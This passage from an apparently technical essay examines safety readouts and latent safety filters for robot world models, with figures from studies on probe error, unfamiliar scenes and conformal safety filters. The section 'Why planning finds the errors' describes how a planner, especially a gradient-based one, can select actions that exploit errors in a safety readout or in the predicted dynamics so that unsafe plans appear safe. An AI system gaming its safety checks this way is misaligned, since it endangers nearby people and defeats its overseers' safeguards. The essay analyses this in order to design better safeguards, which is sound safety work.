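| Reading needed to be 99% sure that the person is beyond 0.5 m | 1.02 m | 1.57 m |
| Share of the time that the reading is below that value | 16% | 31% |

In this example the person is actually within 0.5 m about 7 per cent of the time. A robot that stops whenever it is less than 99 per cent sure that the person is farther away than that would stop more than twice as often as necessary with the better readout, and more than four times as often with the worse one. Real performance could be worse, because R² is an average over all distances. Recordings of robots at work probably contain few close encounters, so the errors may be largest near the 0.5 m limit.

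### Imagined states and unfamiliar scenes

The readout must also work on predicted states. Engineers usually fit a probe to encodings of real frames, but a planner applies the guardrail to states predicted several steps ahead. Prediction errors add to the probe's own errors and can produce states unlike any the probe was fitted to. Fitting and testing the probe on predicted states, labeled with what actually happened, would at least measure the effect of these errors.

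In *stable-worldmodel* (May 2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues tested how world models cope with unfamiliar scenes. They changed one feature of the Push-T simulation at a time and let each model plan as before. LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8 per cent of attempts without any change, 12 per cent when the arm had a new colour and 6 per cent when the background did. The paper's standard comparison gives LeWorldModel a much higher score on unchanged Push-T, 94 per cent, presumably because the two tests used different start and goal positions. Some changes did no harm. PLDM scored 50.8 per cent without any change and 52 per cent with a differently shaped arm.

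Tech Times, which covered the preprint together with the LeJEPA theorem, suggests goal-directed training data could explain this brittleness but acknowledges that neither paper makes this connection. A simpler explanation is that the training images showed few colours. The experiment measured planning, not safety readouts, but encoder errors caused by a new background could affect a guardrail in the same way.

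Stopping the robot when the world model's prediction error is high may not be a sufficient safeguard. In the same study, Maes and colleagues ran 256 planning attempts with LeWorldModel in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings. The average error rose with unfamiliarity, but the errors for successful and failed attempts largely overlapped. An alarm based on this error might detect unfamiliar scenes but would be poor at predicting which plans were about to fail.

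### Why planning finds the errors

A readout that is accurate on average can fail when a planner uses it to choose actions. Suppose a person stands between a robot arm and its goal, and the planner compares 300 direct routes that all pass 0.3 m from the person. The readout's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.22 m. About 56 of the routes will wrongly appear to meet the 0.5 m minimum distance, and the planner will choose one of them because they are shorter than a real detour. Raising the minimum to 1.02 m, the value that gave 99 per cent confidence for a single reading, still leaves a chance of roughly 17 per cent that at least one of the 300 routes will appear to meet it.

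Similar routes have similar errors, so 300 routes give fewer independent chances than this calculation assumes. But a planner that uses gradients doesn't depend on chance. LeCun's slides describe all the cost modules as differentiable, which lets the planner calculate how to change each action to lower the cost. If a small change in the arm's path raises the reading without moving the arm away from the person, gradient descent can follow that change.

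NVIDIA's experiments may show the same effect in the world model itself. When the planner searched freely over actions, every model succeeded in only 3 to 8 per cent of attempts. Without planning, LeWAM's policy succeeded in 80 to 94 per cent on three of the tasks. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the planner exploits errors in the predicted dynamics. The search may instead have been too small, since it tried 192 candidate plans, each consisting of 50 to 350 numbers. Comparing the predicted and actual results of the chosen plans would help to decide between these explanations. If the planner was exploiting errors, the model should have predicted excellent results for the plans that failed.

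Restricting the search to familiar actions helped. NVIDIA's planner searches over the random noise from which the policy generates its actions, so each candidate resembles something in the demonstrations. It also keeps the noise at the magnitude typical of training. Without that step, success on a task with a can fell from 79 to 23 per cent. The penalty in Fu and colleagues' model has a similar purpose. Both methods leave the planner fewer unusual plans that could produce a wrong safety readout, but they don't make the readout itself more accurate.

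### Filters that check each action

Another approach leaves the planner's cost alone and checks its actions before the robot carries them out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy describe such a latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). They start with a classifier that recognises failures in the latent state, such as a spill. A second function, V, estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure. In the simplest form of this calculation, with m(z) for the safety margin of state z and f for the world model,

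V(z) = min{ m(z), max over actions a of V(f(z, a)) }

A cup sliding off a table hasn't broken yet, so m is still positive. But if no action can save the cup, V is negative. When an action would lead to a low V, a backup policy takes over. Nakamura and colleagues learn an approximation of V because their latent state has 544 dimensions, too many to compute V exactly.

V is only as reliable as the imagined futures it is based on. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy give an example in which the training data never showed a robot entering a forbidden region. When the world model simulated actions that led there, the simulated robot jumped from the forbidden region to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will classify the dangerous actions as safe. To prevent this, the paper's method takes the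 world model's uncertainty into account.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a hazard with an image while the robot is running. If the latent space is rotated, the encoded hazard rotates with it, as an encoded goal image would, so nobody has to find an axis that represents the hazard. The difficulty is deciding which similarities to the image should trigger the safety filter. A photograph of a person next to the arm also shows the lighting and the table, but the filter should respond to the person.

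*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. In its simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal past a block that is visible only in the camera images. Hazards are actions that bring the ball into contact with a wall or the block, either immediately or as it brakes afterwards. The paper compares the latent states of a JEPA world model, the same model with safety labels added to its training, and a separate small encoder trained only on safety labels.

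For each one they trained a classifier that gives every action a danger score. They used conformal calibration to set the threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 held-out hazards, and refused any action that scored at or above it. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution, the filter allows it with a probability of at most 11/599, about 1.8 per cent. This bound holds however poor the latent state is, although a poor one usually makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

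| | World model | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The world model's filter misses about one in seven hazards caused by the block, but it still meets the target for hazards overall because most of them involve walls. Similarly, a robot's filter could meet an overall guarantee but miss many of the hazards that involve people.

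The block was entirely missing from the world model's latent state. Mootz and colleagues rendered 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The two latent states in a pair were typically about 80,000 times closer together than those of unrelated scenes, and the filter never distinguished the two scenes. A better probe is unlikely to recover the block. With the separate encoder, the filter gave the right answer for both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs. The block was probably lost because the world model was trained to predict the next latent state and infer the action, and an encoder can do both fairly well without recording a stationary block.

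How a latent state arranges its information also matters. The same type of classifier rejected 25.9 per cent of safe actions when given the simulator's full state, more than it did with the separate encoder. The full state contains all the relevant information, but the encoder had already arranged it in a way that suited the classifier.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of its goals, but 37 per cent of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11 per cent with the block. With the separate encoder's filter, it reached as many goals, while wall contacts fell to 6 per cent and block contacts to 1 per cent. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, largely because they stopped the ball in more than 60 per cent of episodes.

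These results come from one maze and one world model. The conformal bound also assumes that new hazards resemble the calibration hazards, which came from random actions. The bound doesn't yet cover a planner, because a planner selects its actions and this selection makes readout errors dangerous. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to planners for future work.

### Hazards with and without labels

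The separate encoder works well because someone could label the hazard. Cameras, simulators or force sensors can also supply labels for people in view, collisions and excessive contact force. Uncertainty needs no human labels, since developers can measure how much several predictors disagree about the next state. Developers can test each of these readouts on held-out data, including scenes in which only the hazard changes.

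The critic is harder to check. Its output is the expected future intrinsic cost, which engineers can compare with the cost that later occurs, but a single number doesn't show why the critic predicts a low cost for a state. The task might be nearly finished, or the planner might have reached a state in which the critic is wrong. In LeCun's slides, the critic also represents subgoals, and a learned subgoal may not match any concept that people have a name for.

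Unforeseen hazards have no labels, so training an encoder only on collisions does not teach it to record a wet floor or a frayed cable. A world model trained on prediction might record them if they affect what happens next, but the missing block shows that it might not. Label-free methods could search the latent state for such features, although in an exactly Gaussian latent space the directions they find would be arbitrary. A developer could keep both representations, using the safety encoder for known hazards and the world model's uncertainty as a warning about the rest. If neither records a hazard, the robot would need protection that doesn't depend on a latent state, such as a limit on its speed and force.
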